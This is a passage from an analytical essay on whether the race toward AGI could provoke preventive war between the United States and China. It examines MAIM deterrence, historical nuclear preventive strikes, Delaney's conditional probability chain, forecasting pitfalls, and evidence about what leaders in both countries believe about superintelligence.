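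MAIM could thus be right about sabotage even if the risk of war stayed low. The risk of great-power war depends on how often sabotage leads to fighting that kills a thousand people or more. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument for MAIM into separate considerations of this sort, and an analyst can assign probabilities to them.

RAND researchers have written two replies. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses the proposal as an analogue of mutual assured destruction, and the analogy looks strained. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage under MAIM would follow a judgement that a rival's research was a bid for dominance rather than an ordinary commercial product, and the two sides could honestly disagree about that. A state that relies on MAIM may also have to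 carry out its threat whenever its rival makes good progress, while a nuclear power has to do so only if it is attacked.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr calls MAIM compelling but objects to great powers using threats of attack to limit AI. He would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In the terms of the example, restraint and assurance raise the share a declining state can expect to get later, and resilience makes an attack less likely to work.

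*Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider AI projects fairly easy to sabotage, so they present MAIM mainly as a description of the superpowers' current position. If leaders facing a strategic monopoly would turn to preventive action anyway, it is safer for everyone to understand the threat in advance. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who hopes the temptation to act preventively will disappear if nobody mentions it. It is a weaker reply to Mazarr, because restraint and assurance are meant to reduce that temptation.

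The two camps disagree most sharply about whether data centres should be vulnerable. Under MAIM, vulnerability keeps the peace, because a state that can't protect its project won't risk provoking its rivals. According to Clark, Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no rival believes a few strikes could stop AGI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, along with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, in a strategy that doesn't depend on winning the race or slowing it.

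Resilience seems the better choice if projects are hard to observe, because deterrence under MAIM then works badly and vulnerable projects are more likely to be attacked on suspicion alone. The case for MAIM would be much stronger if inspectors could reliably see what each side was training. But hardening everything at once could alarm a rival, which might see it as preparation for a bid that the rival would soon be unable to stop. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats such choices as games between racing states.

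### What earlier preventive attacks suggest

Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons, which could also shift the balance of power quickly and for good.

| Target | Potential attacker | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | United States | No attack | First Soviet test in August 1949 |
| China, 1963–64 | United States | Considered and rejected | First Chinese test in October 1964 |
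| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Considered, not carried out | China's arsenal grew |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq expanded a secret programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Bombed a reactor | Syria did not rebuild it |
| Iran, around 2010 | United States and Israel, by most accounts | Damaged centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm | Iran replaced them |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States | Bombed nuclear sites | The same two states attacked again in February 2026 |

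None of the four attacks in the table hit a state with nuclear weapons, and none was a war between great powers. The three cases that involved two great powers all ended without an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites two precedents for preventive action, American planning against China in the early 1960s and the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, but neither attack happened.

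The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 is the closest parallel to the situation that worries Burdette and Demelash most, and the United States did not start a war to preserve it. The United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of western Europe. American intelligence also thought a Soviet bomb was most likely to arrive in 1953, four years later than it did. This illustrates one way that uncertainty about a power shift keeps the peace: a government that expects to have several more years to decide on war may run out of time.

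In 1963 American officials raised the idea of joint action against China's nuclear programme with the Soviet Union, which did not take it up. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and American satellites had photographed its test site. In 1969, when China had a small nuclear arsenal, a Soviet official asked an American official how the United States would respond if the Soviet Union attacked Chinese nuclear sites.

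We can't estimate a rate from these cases, because they are a handful of famous ones and nobody has a complete list of the times a government considered attacking and decided against it. Statistical work on a larger set of disputes has a related problem. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a proper test needs a measure of how leaders expected power to shift, but the usual data record only how it did shift. The cases do suggest that governments strike when retaliation looks bearable, and that great powers have so far been unwilling to fight each other over a technology alone.

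Large data centres are easy to find and, so far, easy to damage. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) describes how a fault at one Amazon data centre in Virginia in October 2025 caused more than 6.5 million website outages, and how such sites depend on transformers, copper cabling and other hardware with fragile supply chains. States have also begun to treat data centres as targets. Drones struck Amazon's data centres during the war between the United States and Iran, according to *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures*, and some countries are considering smaller, scattered sites in response. But those strikes happened during a war, so they are weak evidence about whether a government would start one by bombing a data centre.

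Software is a much worse target than a reactor. A developer can copy a model's weights to another site in advance, so destroying the building where the model was trained need not destroy the model. The methods used to train it survive in other files and in researchers' heads, as Iraqi scientists' knowledge survived the bombing of Osirak. Chips are harder to replace, so an attacker that wanted a lasting delay would do better to hit the supply of advanced chips, a large share of which comes from Taiwan. A preventive war over AGI might therefore look to most people like a war over Taiwan.

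Banks, hospitals and government offices may depend on the same data centres as AI research, so an attack could harm many civilians and provoke a stronger response than bombing an isolated reactor would. AI development also has no equivalent of a nuclear test, which other states can detect from thousands of kilometres away. Without such a signal, a government trying to prevent a rival's AGI could strike years too early or after the decisive model had finished training.

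Stuxnet is probably the most useful precedent. It did limited damage, Iran recovered, and no war followed directly. Similar sabotage of an AI project could be even harder to recognise, since training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. A successful covert attack is therefore less likely to provoke retaliation, but a nervous government could also mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage and respond to it.

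## What does a chain of conditional probabilities show?

Before a preventive war over AGI can begin, a government has to fear its rival's project and act against it, and the rival has to fight back. A chained decomposition estimates the probability of each step on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened, then multiplies the results:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

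Suppose a crisis over AI has a 20% chance of happening, such a crisis has a 30% chance of leading to an attack, and an attack has a 50% chance of leading to war. Multiplying these invented numbers gives a 3% chance of war by this route. This method works even when the events influence each other, as long as each probability is conditional on the steps before it.

A chain of conditional probabilities doesn't need an estimate of the baseline risk of war. If a war starts because one state sabotaged another's AI project, the probability of that war counts towards AI's marginal contribution, unless something else would have started it anyway.

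### Delaney's chain

In an analysis of MAIM published by IAPS in December 2025, Oscar Delaney tests the claim by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. He assigns his own probability to each step. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads in AI and China is the saboteur.

Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By disempowered, he means that the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power. He expects China to follow AI much more closely in the coming years, but thinks its establishment may struggle to take such futuristic ideas seriously.

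If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months. The mildest attacks he lists are cyberattacks and covert sabotage, such as paying American criminals to cut a data centre's cables. He considers more extreme attacks much less likely, such as assassinating researchers, firing conventional missiles at data centres, or setting off nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics.

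He estimates that if China causes such a delay, there is a 60% chance the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 gives about 25%.

That 25% is the chance that China forces a slowdown and the United States accepts it. It is not the chance of war. Delaney's figures also imply probabilities for the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
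|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 0.3 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

War seems most likely in the last row, but Delaney does not estimate the chance that a confrontation of this kind would become a war. The risk of war would be about 3% if that chance were 20%, and about 10% if it were 60%.

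Either figure is defensible, because refusing to back down can mean many things. Delaney notes that the United States might carry on in hardened underground data centres or spread its training over many sites. A commenter on Delaney's post suggests that American hawks could retaliate with cyberattacks of their own, which would be easier to justify than a wider war. Missile strikes would be far more dangerous because, according to Delaney, China doesn't seem able to launch a long-range strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear.

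The chain leaves out some wars. An attack that causes only three months' delay belongs in the second row of the table, although it could anger Washington just as much. If China tried and failed in half of the cases in that row, and a tenth of those failures led to war, this would add 1.4 percentage points. China might also attack without expecting to be disempowered, perhaps to keep up with the United States. And the United States could exchange missile strikes with China for a month before backing down, which would probably count as a great-power war.

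The chain might also include wars that AI did not cause. Delaney remarks that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. In that case, the attacks could make the war worse but would not have started it.

The chain also has no end date, and it applies only if the United States is heading for superintelligence on its own. If there were a 50% chance of that within ten years, the 3% and 10% estimates would fall to about 2% and 5%. An analyst would need to make this adjustment before comparing them with the illustrative ten-year baseline of 4.9%.

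### How far the answer moves

If each of the three steps in Delaney's chain had a 40% probability, the chance of a forced slowdown would be 6%. At 80% each, it would be 51%. Doubling all three probabilities multiplies the result by eight, so people who disagree moderately about each step can reach very different estimates. Counting only milder attacks, the reader who expected American hawks to prefer cyberattacks put the steps at 90%, 95% and 70%, which multiply to about 60%. Another reader thought 70% was much too high for the first step.

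The chance of a confrontation, in which China attacks and the United States does not back down, varies much less when all the steps move together than when they move in opposite directions. It is about 10% with every step at 0.4 and 13% with every step at 0.8, because the higher chance that the United States backs down largely offsets the higher chance that China attacks. It rises to 38% if the two Chinese steps are at 0.8 and the American one is at 0.4, and falls to 3% if those values are swapped. If the chance that a confrontation leads to war also varies, between 20% and 60%, the risk of war ranges from 0.6% to 23%.

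People who use the same chain may interpret a step differently. The reader who gave 70% for the last step was mostly unsure whether sabotage would slow the United States down at all. Delaney's definition of the second step had already settled that question, so this reader's remaining 30% is not an estimate of the chance of a dangerous confrontation.

### Smaller wars that draw in great powers

Great-power wars can also grow out of smaller ones. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang offer two models of this in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. Their Model A follows individual conflicts step by step:

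risk = rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that create pressure to escalate × (1 − share of those that are successfully calmed).

Suppose that five smaller wars begin each year, 10% of them draw in great powers on opposing sides, 10% of those create serious pressure to escalate, and diplomacy works 95% of the time. The risk is then 0.25% a year. If diplomacy works only 90% of the time, the risk doubles to 0.5%, because the failure rate has doubled. (The paper labels the result a probability of great-power war given a smaller war, but including the rate of smaller wars makes it a yearly frequency.)

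Model B is about the general climate between great powers:

risk = instability effect × baseline rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars.

The instability effect is a multiplier, and a value of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference. If great powers have a 10% chance of a crisis each year and 5% of crises become wars, the baseline risk of war is 0.5% a year. An instability effect of 1.2 raises the yearly risk to 0.6% and the ten-year risk from 4.9% to 5.8%.

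The multiplier in Model B measures the effect of smaller wars, not of AI. If the multiplier would have been 1.2 without AI and is 1.3 with it, AI adds only 0.05 percentage points to the annual risk of great-power war.

The two models have different policy implications. A dispute in the South China Sea might be dangerous mainly because it could draw in the United States directly. Diplomats can reduce this Model A risk by managing the dispute. Many small wars, each unlikely to spread, could still damage trust or encourage an arms race. Reducing this Model B risk may require arms control or managing alliances better.

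Kempkey and colleagues judge whether AI raises or lowers each term, but not by how much. They think that, as AI advances, great powers are likely to become more involved in smaller wars and pressure to escalate is likely to grow, while efforts to calm crises are somewhat likely to become less effective. They borrow these words from a scale that British intelligence analysts use for events that either happen or don't. The words therefore express confidence that a term will rise or fall, so a rise described as "very likely" could still be very small.

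The size of AI's effect on each probability matters a great deal. If AI raised involvement, escalation and the failure rate of diplomacy by 20% each, the 0.25% risk in the Model A example would become 0.43%. If it raised each by 2%, which would also fit the paper's verdicts, the risk would be 0.27%.

Some of the terms may also offset each other. AI-enabled proxies make it cheaper for a great power to get involved, but also easier to deny involvement, which can help prevent escalation. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and Kempkey and colleagues blame the escalation of 2022 on its decision to abandon them. In all their judgements, they assume that capable AI spreads to smaller states and armed groups, but they don't forecast when.

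The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others. The researchers consider it close to certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. In Ukraine, for example, a system called Avengers flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. They are much less sure that this makes great-power war more likely, partly because cheap drones have made massed armoured attacks extremely expensive, which favours defenders. The evidence about the drones is good, but how great powers will react to them is still unknown.

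### The Cold War zero

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposing sides in dozens of proxy wars but never went to war with each other directly. The simplest explanation is that proxy wars rarely came close to causing a direct war.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that the risk was high and that governments narrowly contained it. They point out that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. The political scientist Paul Huth studied 58 cases in which great powers committed themselves to defending allies, and the adversary escalated anyway in 41.4% of them. During one rushed alert of Minuteman nuclear missiles in Montana, a single crew could physically have launched them without authority.

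These examples show that the Cold War was dangerous, but they are only indirect evidence about proxy wars. Most false alarms were unrelated to proxy wars, and an adversary could escalate against an ally without starting a superpower war.

The absence of superpower wars doesn't by itself show which explanation is right. Suppose there were 40 proxy wars. If 20% of them created serious pressure to escalate and diplomacy failed in 5% of those cases, each war had a 1% chance of becoming a superpower war. If only 2% created such pressure but diplomacy failed half the time, the chance was also 1%. Either way, there was a 67% chance of getting through all 40 without a superpower war.

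The two explanations give very different estimates of how much risk AI adds. Suppose AI raises the failure rate of diplomacy by five percentage points. In the high-pressure case, failures rise from 5% to 10% and the risk doubles. In the low-pressure case, they rise from 50% to 55% and the risk grows by only a tenth. To choose between the explanations, historians would need to count how many proxy wars on a full list came close to a superpower clash, rather than start from the famous crises.

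The Cold War count of zero also depends on including only the two superpowers. The Korean War, which began as a civil conflict, involved the United States and China and is on Levy's list of great-power wars. Including it raises the count to one. China had no nuclear weapons at the time, however, so a similar war might be less likely now.

### Steps that depend on each other

Delaney describes his three premises as "largely independent". He also says that China may be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, and that the United States may not race if it expects to have to back down. The reader who reached 60% thought the steps were very highly correlated, since China would keep up a campaign of cyberattacks only if it seemed to be working.

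None of this matters if the 60% for the United States backing down is already conditional on China having attacked. But forecasters can easily give their general impression of how cautious Washington is instead. The table shows how much difference that could make. In every row, China has an average 60% chance of causing the delay, and the United States would back down in 60% of possible futures.

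| How the steps are related | Forced slowdown | United States does not back down |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 25% | 17% |
| China attacks mainly when Washington is likely to give way | 34% | 8% |
| Hostility makes both governments bolder | 19% | 23% |

In the second row, Washington is cautious in half of the possible futures and always backs down, and China acts in 90% of those futures. In the other half, Washington backs down only 20% of the time and China acts in 30% of them. In the third row, hostile relations raise China's chance of acting to 90% and cut Washington's chance of backing down to 30%. In calmer times, China's chance of acting is 30% and Washington's chance of backing down is 90%.

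The chance of a confrontation almost triples from the second row to the third, though the averages are the same. The second row seems more realistic for sabotage that China plans carefully in peacetime, and the third for an attack during a crisis. An analyst could make a separate estimate for each situation.

### Why long chains tend to give low answers

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% chance. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to describe three mistakes people make with such estimates.

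He thinks the most important mistake is estimating a step's probability without fully assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%. A candidate who keeps winning is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. Similarly, an analyst who thinks a Chinese missile attack on American data centres is very unlikely has to imagine that it has happened and consider what it would reveal about China's leaders. They might be more frightened or more reckless than the analyst had believed, which would make the next step towards war more likely.

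People also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding steps tends to lower the result. Delaney's 60% for the second step could be split into the chance that China makes a serious attack and the chance that the attack causes a six-month delay. Each would have to be about 77% for their product to stay at 60%. Someone who gave a cautious-sounding 65% to each would get 42%, and the chance of a forced slowdown would fall from 25% to 18%.

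In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply ten probabilities to get a 0.4% chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They concede that such a framework is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say they chose steps general enough to cover many routes and estimated each step's probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, they think the approach of AGI would make war more likely, and give a 30% chance that war derails AGI.

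That 30% is one of the few published figures for war in a world approaching AGI, but it isn't an estimate of great-power war. It includes a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that leads only to sanctions, because the sanctions would shut down most of the world's production of AI chips. It also includes wars that would have happened without AGI.

Some evidence suggests that multiplying conditional probabilities gives a lower answer than asking forecasters for the overall probability directly. Joe Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports superforecasters' estimates for six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe from AI. Multiplying their median answers gives about 0.2%, but their median direct estimate that all six are true was 1%. Some of the gap may come from multiplying medians, and the direct estimate isn't necessarily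 better.

Several people object to calling the method a fallacy. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asks whether the fallacy is breaking an event into stages or making particular mistakes while doing so. Another recalls that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, routinely broke questions into stages. Carlsmith, replying to a similar criticism in a comment on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, says that not breaking a claim down can hide how many things must all be true for it to hold. This seems right for war over AGI, because a vivid story about a Chinese attack makes it easy to forget that the United States might choose not to fight.

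The tendency towards low answers doesn't always lower the estimated risk of war. If the true chance of the United States backing down were 95%, an analyst who was reluctant to give such a high figure and said 60% would underestimate the chance of a forced slowdown, but would put the chance of a confrontation at 17% instead of 2%.

### Routes the chain leaves out

Yudkowsky's remaining mistake is to forget that there may be other ways to reach the same outcome. A forecast about nuclear war shows how this can happen. In October 2022 Samotsvety (2022) estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London after spreading escalation from the war in Ukraine:

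| Step | Probability, given the previous step |
|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month | 5.3% |
| Nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine within a month of that | 2.5% |
| London is hit within a month of that | 14% |

The product is about 0.02%. When the forecasters directly estimated the chance of London being hit in October, their pooled answer was 0.066%, more than three times as high, even though it covered a shorter period. Some of this gap is expected because the direct question included attacks that did not begin with Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. One forecaster thought most of the global nuclear risk still came from false alarms.

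The choice of steps can also influence the answer. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's report examines how a catastrophe could happen rather than how the world could reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. An analyst of great-power war could similarly list what must go right for peace to last. If peace required Washington to reassure Beijing, both governments to restrain their hawks, and their crisis hotline to work, each with an 80% chance, peace would have only a 51% chance. But peace might survive without the hotline, so this chain exaggerates the danger. If an analyst estimates the chance of war with one chain and the chance of peace with another, and the two don't add up to 100%, at least one estimate is wrong.

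*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of the opposite error, in which listing many alternative ways for an event to happen can make the estimate too high. Ten independent routes to war, each given a 3% chance, produce a total chance of 26%, and few people would feel confident enough to give a far-fetched route 0.01% instead of 3%.

### Improving a chain

A product of probabilities can look more precise than the guesses behind it. In Samotsvety's exercise, the seven forecasters' answers ranged from 0.1% to 27% for Russia using a nuclear weapon within a month, and from 0.2% to 99.85% for London being hit within a month of the conflict spreading. Multiplying the highest answer at each step gives about 8%, roughly 400 times the pooled result. One forecaster worried about using several conditional steps because nobody knows how governments would behave once someone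 had broken the taboo on nuclear weapons.

A chain can still help people find out why they disagree. When a nuclear expert's estimate was about ten times as high as Samotsvety's forecast from March 2022, Samotsvety traced most of the gap to two differences. The expert's doubt that people would get out of London in time accounted for a factor of three, and a different way of averaging some earlier estimates accounted for a factor of 1.5 to 3. Two people who disagree about war over AGI could compare their chains in the same way.

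Analysts can also check that related forecasts are consistent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of an AI forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. At least one of these must be wrong. The paper finds such contradictions common when language models answer related questions separately. It suggests using the reasoning behind each forecast to decide which to change, since just making the numbers agree may make the better forecast worse. In Delaney's chain, the chance of an attack that causes a six-month delay can't be higher than the chance of any attack.

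Modeling China's choice may improve the estimate for the step in which it decides whether to attack. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, tested this idea with 96 people in Spain. The participants forecast three decisions, including whether Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. They also estimated what she thought her chance of winning was, and the lowest chance at which she would call an election. The researchers then used four rules to turn these two estimates into a forecast.

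The estimated chance of an attack depends on the choice of rule. Suppose an analyst thinks China would attack if it saw at least a 50% chance of success, but that it sees only a 40% chance. A rule that assumes China calculates perfectly, and that the analyst knows its thinking perfectly, gives no chance of an attack. If the analyst's uncertainty about the ten-point gap has a standard deviation of 20 points, the chance is 31%. A rule that divides 40 by the sum of 40 and 50 gives 44%.

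In the experiment, the rule that assumed perfect calculation did worse than people's direct forecasts, and the other three did better on average. Those three made the weakest forecasters more accurate but the best ones less accurate, partly because they pulled forecasts towards 50%. About half of the resulting forecasts were still less accurate than always answering 50%. The method may be more useful to people who know little about Chinese decision-making than to specialists. Specialists might still benefit, since participants who changed their direct forecasts after thinking through the two estimates became more accurate.

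The most useful change to Delaney's chain would probably be to turn it into a tree. A chain follows one path, whereas the conditional trees that McCaslin and colleagues asked experts to draw can branch at each event. Suppose that a China expecting to be disempowered has a 20% chance of doing nothing serious, a 70% chance of relying on cyberattacks and covert sabotage, and a 10% chance of firing missiles. Suppose also that sabotage has a 3% chance of leading to war, whether or not it causes a delay, and firing missiles has a 60% chance. With Delaney's 70% for the first step, the risk of war is about 6%, and roughly three-quarters of it comes from the missiles. On these invented figures, studying what might lead China to fire missiles would be more useful than refining the estimated chance of a six-month delay.

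## Do leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than what AI can do?

Leaders' beliefs matter more for deliberate war, because a government decides whether to attack based on what it expects. In the two-period example, the declining state compares war with the peace it thinks it will get, and it makes the same choice whether or not its forecast is right. Patell and Guest argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals who are afraid enough of a decisive strategic advantage from AI could take extreme preventive action against the United States, even though such an advantage may be technically impossible.

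What AI can do still matters, because governments learn from it and because it affects who would win a war. But an analyst who models only capabilities will miss wars fought over an advantage that doesn't exist, and will predict wars that never start because no government saw a real advantage coming.

### Four beliefs

A government that fears falling behind has a motive for preventive war only if it thinks that AGI is near, that AGI would give decisive power, that its rival will get there first, and that the rival would use AGI against it. Burdette and Demelash's four variables depend on beliefs like these. A government that expects AGI in 2060 can put off deciding whether to attack, and one that sees AGI as another useful technology has little to fear from a rival's lead. A government that expects to catch up within months loses little by waiting. British officials could believe that the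 United States will soon build a decisive AGI and still have no reason to attack, because they don't expect the United States to use it against them.

The government need not be certain of any of this. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that AGI arrives within five years, a 50% chance that AGI would be decisive, a 70% chance that the rival gets it first, and a 50% chance that the rival would then use it against the government. If each probability is conditional on the earlier events, multiplying them gives about a 10% chance of being crushed. Delaney's estimate of a 70% chance that China would expect to be disempowered covers only decisive power and hostile use, because he assumes that the United States alone has superintelligence.

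### False alarms and missed warnings

Suppose a decisive advantage is within reach in 20% of possible worlds. Leaders correctly believe this in half of those worlds and wrongly believe it in 10% of the rest. They therefore hold the belief in 18% of all worlds (10% correctly and 8% wrongly), so it is wrong in 44% of the worlds where they hold it.

Suppose also that the belief leads to war one time in ten. The risk of war is then 1.8%, and 0.8 percentage points of that come from worlds where AI offers no decisive advantage. Capabilities do make a difference, since war is five times as likely in a world with a decisive advantage (5%) as in one without (1%), but worlds without one are four times as common.

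Better intelligence could reduce missed warnings, false alarms or both:

| Quality of intelligence | Believe when it is real | Believe when it is not | Believe overall | Mistaken when they believe | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 10% | 18% | 44% | 1.8% |
| Fewer missed warnings | 90% | 10% | 26% | 31% | 2.6% |
| Fewer false alarms | 50% | 2% | 12% | 14% | 1.2% |
| Fewer of both | 90% | 2% | 20% | 8% | 2.0% |

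In the last row, leaders make far fewer mistakes than at the start, but war is slightly more likely. Even perfect intelligence would leave the risk at 2%, because leaders would then recognise every real advantage. In general, perfect intelligence raises the risk if

r(1 − s) > (1 − r)f,

where r is the share of worlds with a real advantage, s is the chance that leaders notice it, and f is the chance that they imagine one that isn't there. With these error rates, the two sides are equal when r is about 17%. If a real advantage were at hand in only 5% of worlds, perfect intelligence would cut the risk from 1.2% to 0.5%. Someone who thinks a decisive advantage very unlikely should therefore expect better intelligence to make war less likely.

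The table assumes that leaders act on a mistaken belief as often as on a correct one. Leaders might hesitate more when their evidence is thin, which would make false alarms less dangerous than the table suggests. The table also leaves out what happens if leaders miss a real advantage and their rival uses it.

### What American leaders appear to believe

American officials talk as if a great deal depends on AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The clearest statement about decisive power comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as paraphrased by Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026). By Sheehan's account, Bessent thinks that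 a China with superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient.

Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders believe because leaders also use them to argue for policies. The Trump administration cites the danger of losing ground to competitors when it argues against regulating AI, and technology companies have cited the same danger in their lobbying. A politician can find this argument useful without expecting superintelligence.

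The term a government uses for AI is even weaker evidence of what it expects from the technology, because it can adopt a term before deciding what it means. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that regulators got 60 days to define the new term.

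Spending is usually better evidence, because it costs something. Patell and Guest cite military contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, and a provision in the 2026 defence bill for an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose work would include a strategy for adopting AGI. Both are cheap next to a defence budget of hundreds of billions of dollars, and both would make sense to an official who expected only better software.

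Chip exports suggest the opposite. Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls and now lets Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. An official who thought that the winner of the AI race would win everything would need a good reason to let a rival buy chips. There are possible reasons, such as keeping Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, but the sales are still stronger evidence of what officials believe than their slogans are.

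### What Chinese leaders appear to believe

Xi Jinping called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" in January 2026 and compared it to the industrial revolution, according to OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech*. He also ranked it with quantum computing and biotechnology. In July he warned that unequal access to AI was creating "new historical injustices" and promoted open models as a remedy, according to Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026). Xi treats AI as enormously important in these remarks, but he is discussing development and access rather than one country disarming another.

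Xi also uses his speeches to give instructions. Paul Triolo, a China analyst, explains in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of expert comments, that Xi uses Politburo study sessions to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. A leader who wants factories to adopt AI will talk about that regardless of what he privately thinks about superintelligence.

Planning documents are a better guide to priorities. The Party's recommendations for the 2026–30 Five-Year Plan listed "embodied" AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines, alongside hydrogen, nuclear fusion and 6G, according to China Daily (2026). The plan itself is about 140 pages long, and less than half a sentence of it might refer to AGI. Commenters on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* disagree about how to read that passage, partly because the Chinese phrase is ambiguous.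 If Chinese leaders thought AGI would decide the balance of power, the plan would probably give it more space, although a public plan would not describe a secret project.

Specialists have drawn opposite conclusions from this record. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues that Beijing is pursuing long-term development instead. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published a month later, argues that the Party-state now sees general intelligence as both attainable and necessary. The Jamestown argument relies partly on what companies say, including a claim by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is a certainty. Such statements are better evidence of Alibaba's views than of the Politburo's, since, as *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out, Beijing does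 not fully control Chinese companies. The same essay says that prominent scientists help shape policy, so their views are worth following as indirect clues to what leaders believe.

China's top leaders don't answer surveys about AGI, so interviews with people who study them are probably the nearest substitute. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every development into a story about approaching AGI, while China's political leadership does not. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei 2026) similarly describes Chinese officials as focused on state control and wide domestic use. The economist Martin Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people realise but see themselves as fast followers. A government would have less reason to fear an American lead if it shared the companies' confidence, or if it agreed with *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou 2026) that the gap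 between the two countries' best models is steadily narrowing.

The most direct official comment on American AI came in September 2026 from Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. He called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated by Cowhig, 2026). *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not claim that anyone had used either against China. The first of the six risks he listed was political. He wrote that hostile forces were using AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation.

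Chen's essay shows that a very senior official sees American models as a security threat and assumes that China's enemies will use AI against the Party. It doesn't show that he expects superintelligence. A security minister also has an institutional interest in finding threats, so his colleagues may be less worried than he is.

On this evidence, neither government clearly holds all four beliefs. Some American leaders seem to think AI will be decisive, but Trump insists that the United States is ahead. Chinese leaders have more reason to fear that their rival will reach AGI first, but they have given little public sign that they think the lead would be decisive. Preventive war would become more likely if Beijing adopted Bessent's view of superintelligence, or if Washington concluded that China was about to overtake it.

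### Science fiction or a live threat?

Officials may never take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023), the policy analyst O'Shaughnessy called the idea "sci-fi-esque" and argued that AI's risks are often more evolutionary than revolutionary. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to react the same way. They point out that officials who dismiss superintelligence are less likely to fight over it, but also less likely to guard against AI that escapes human control.

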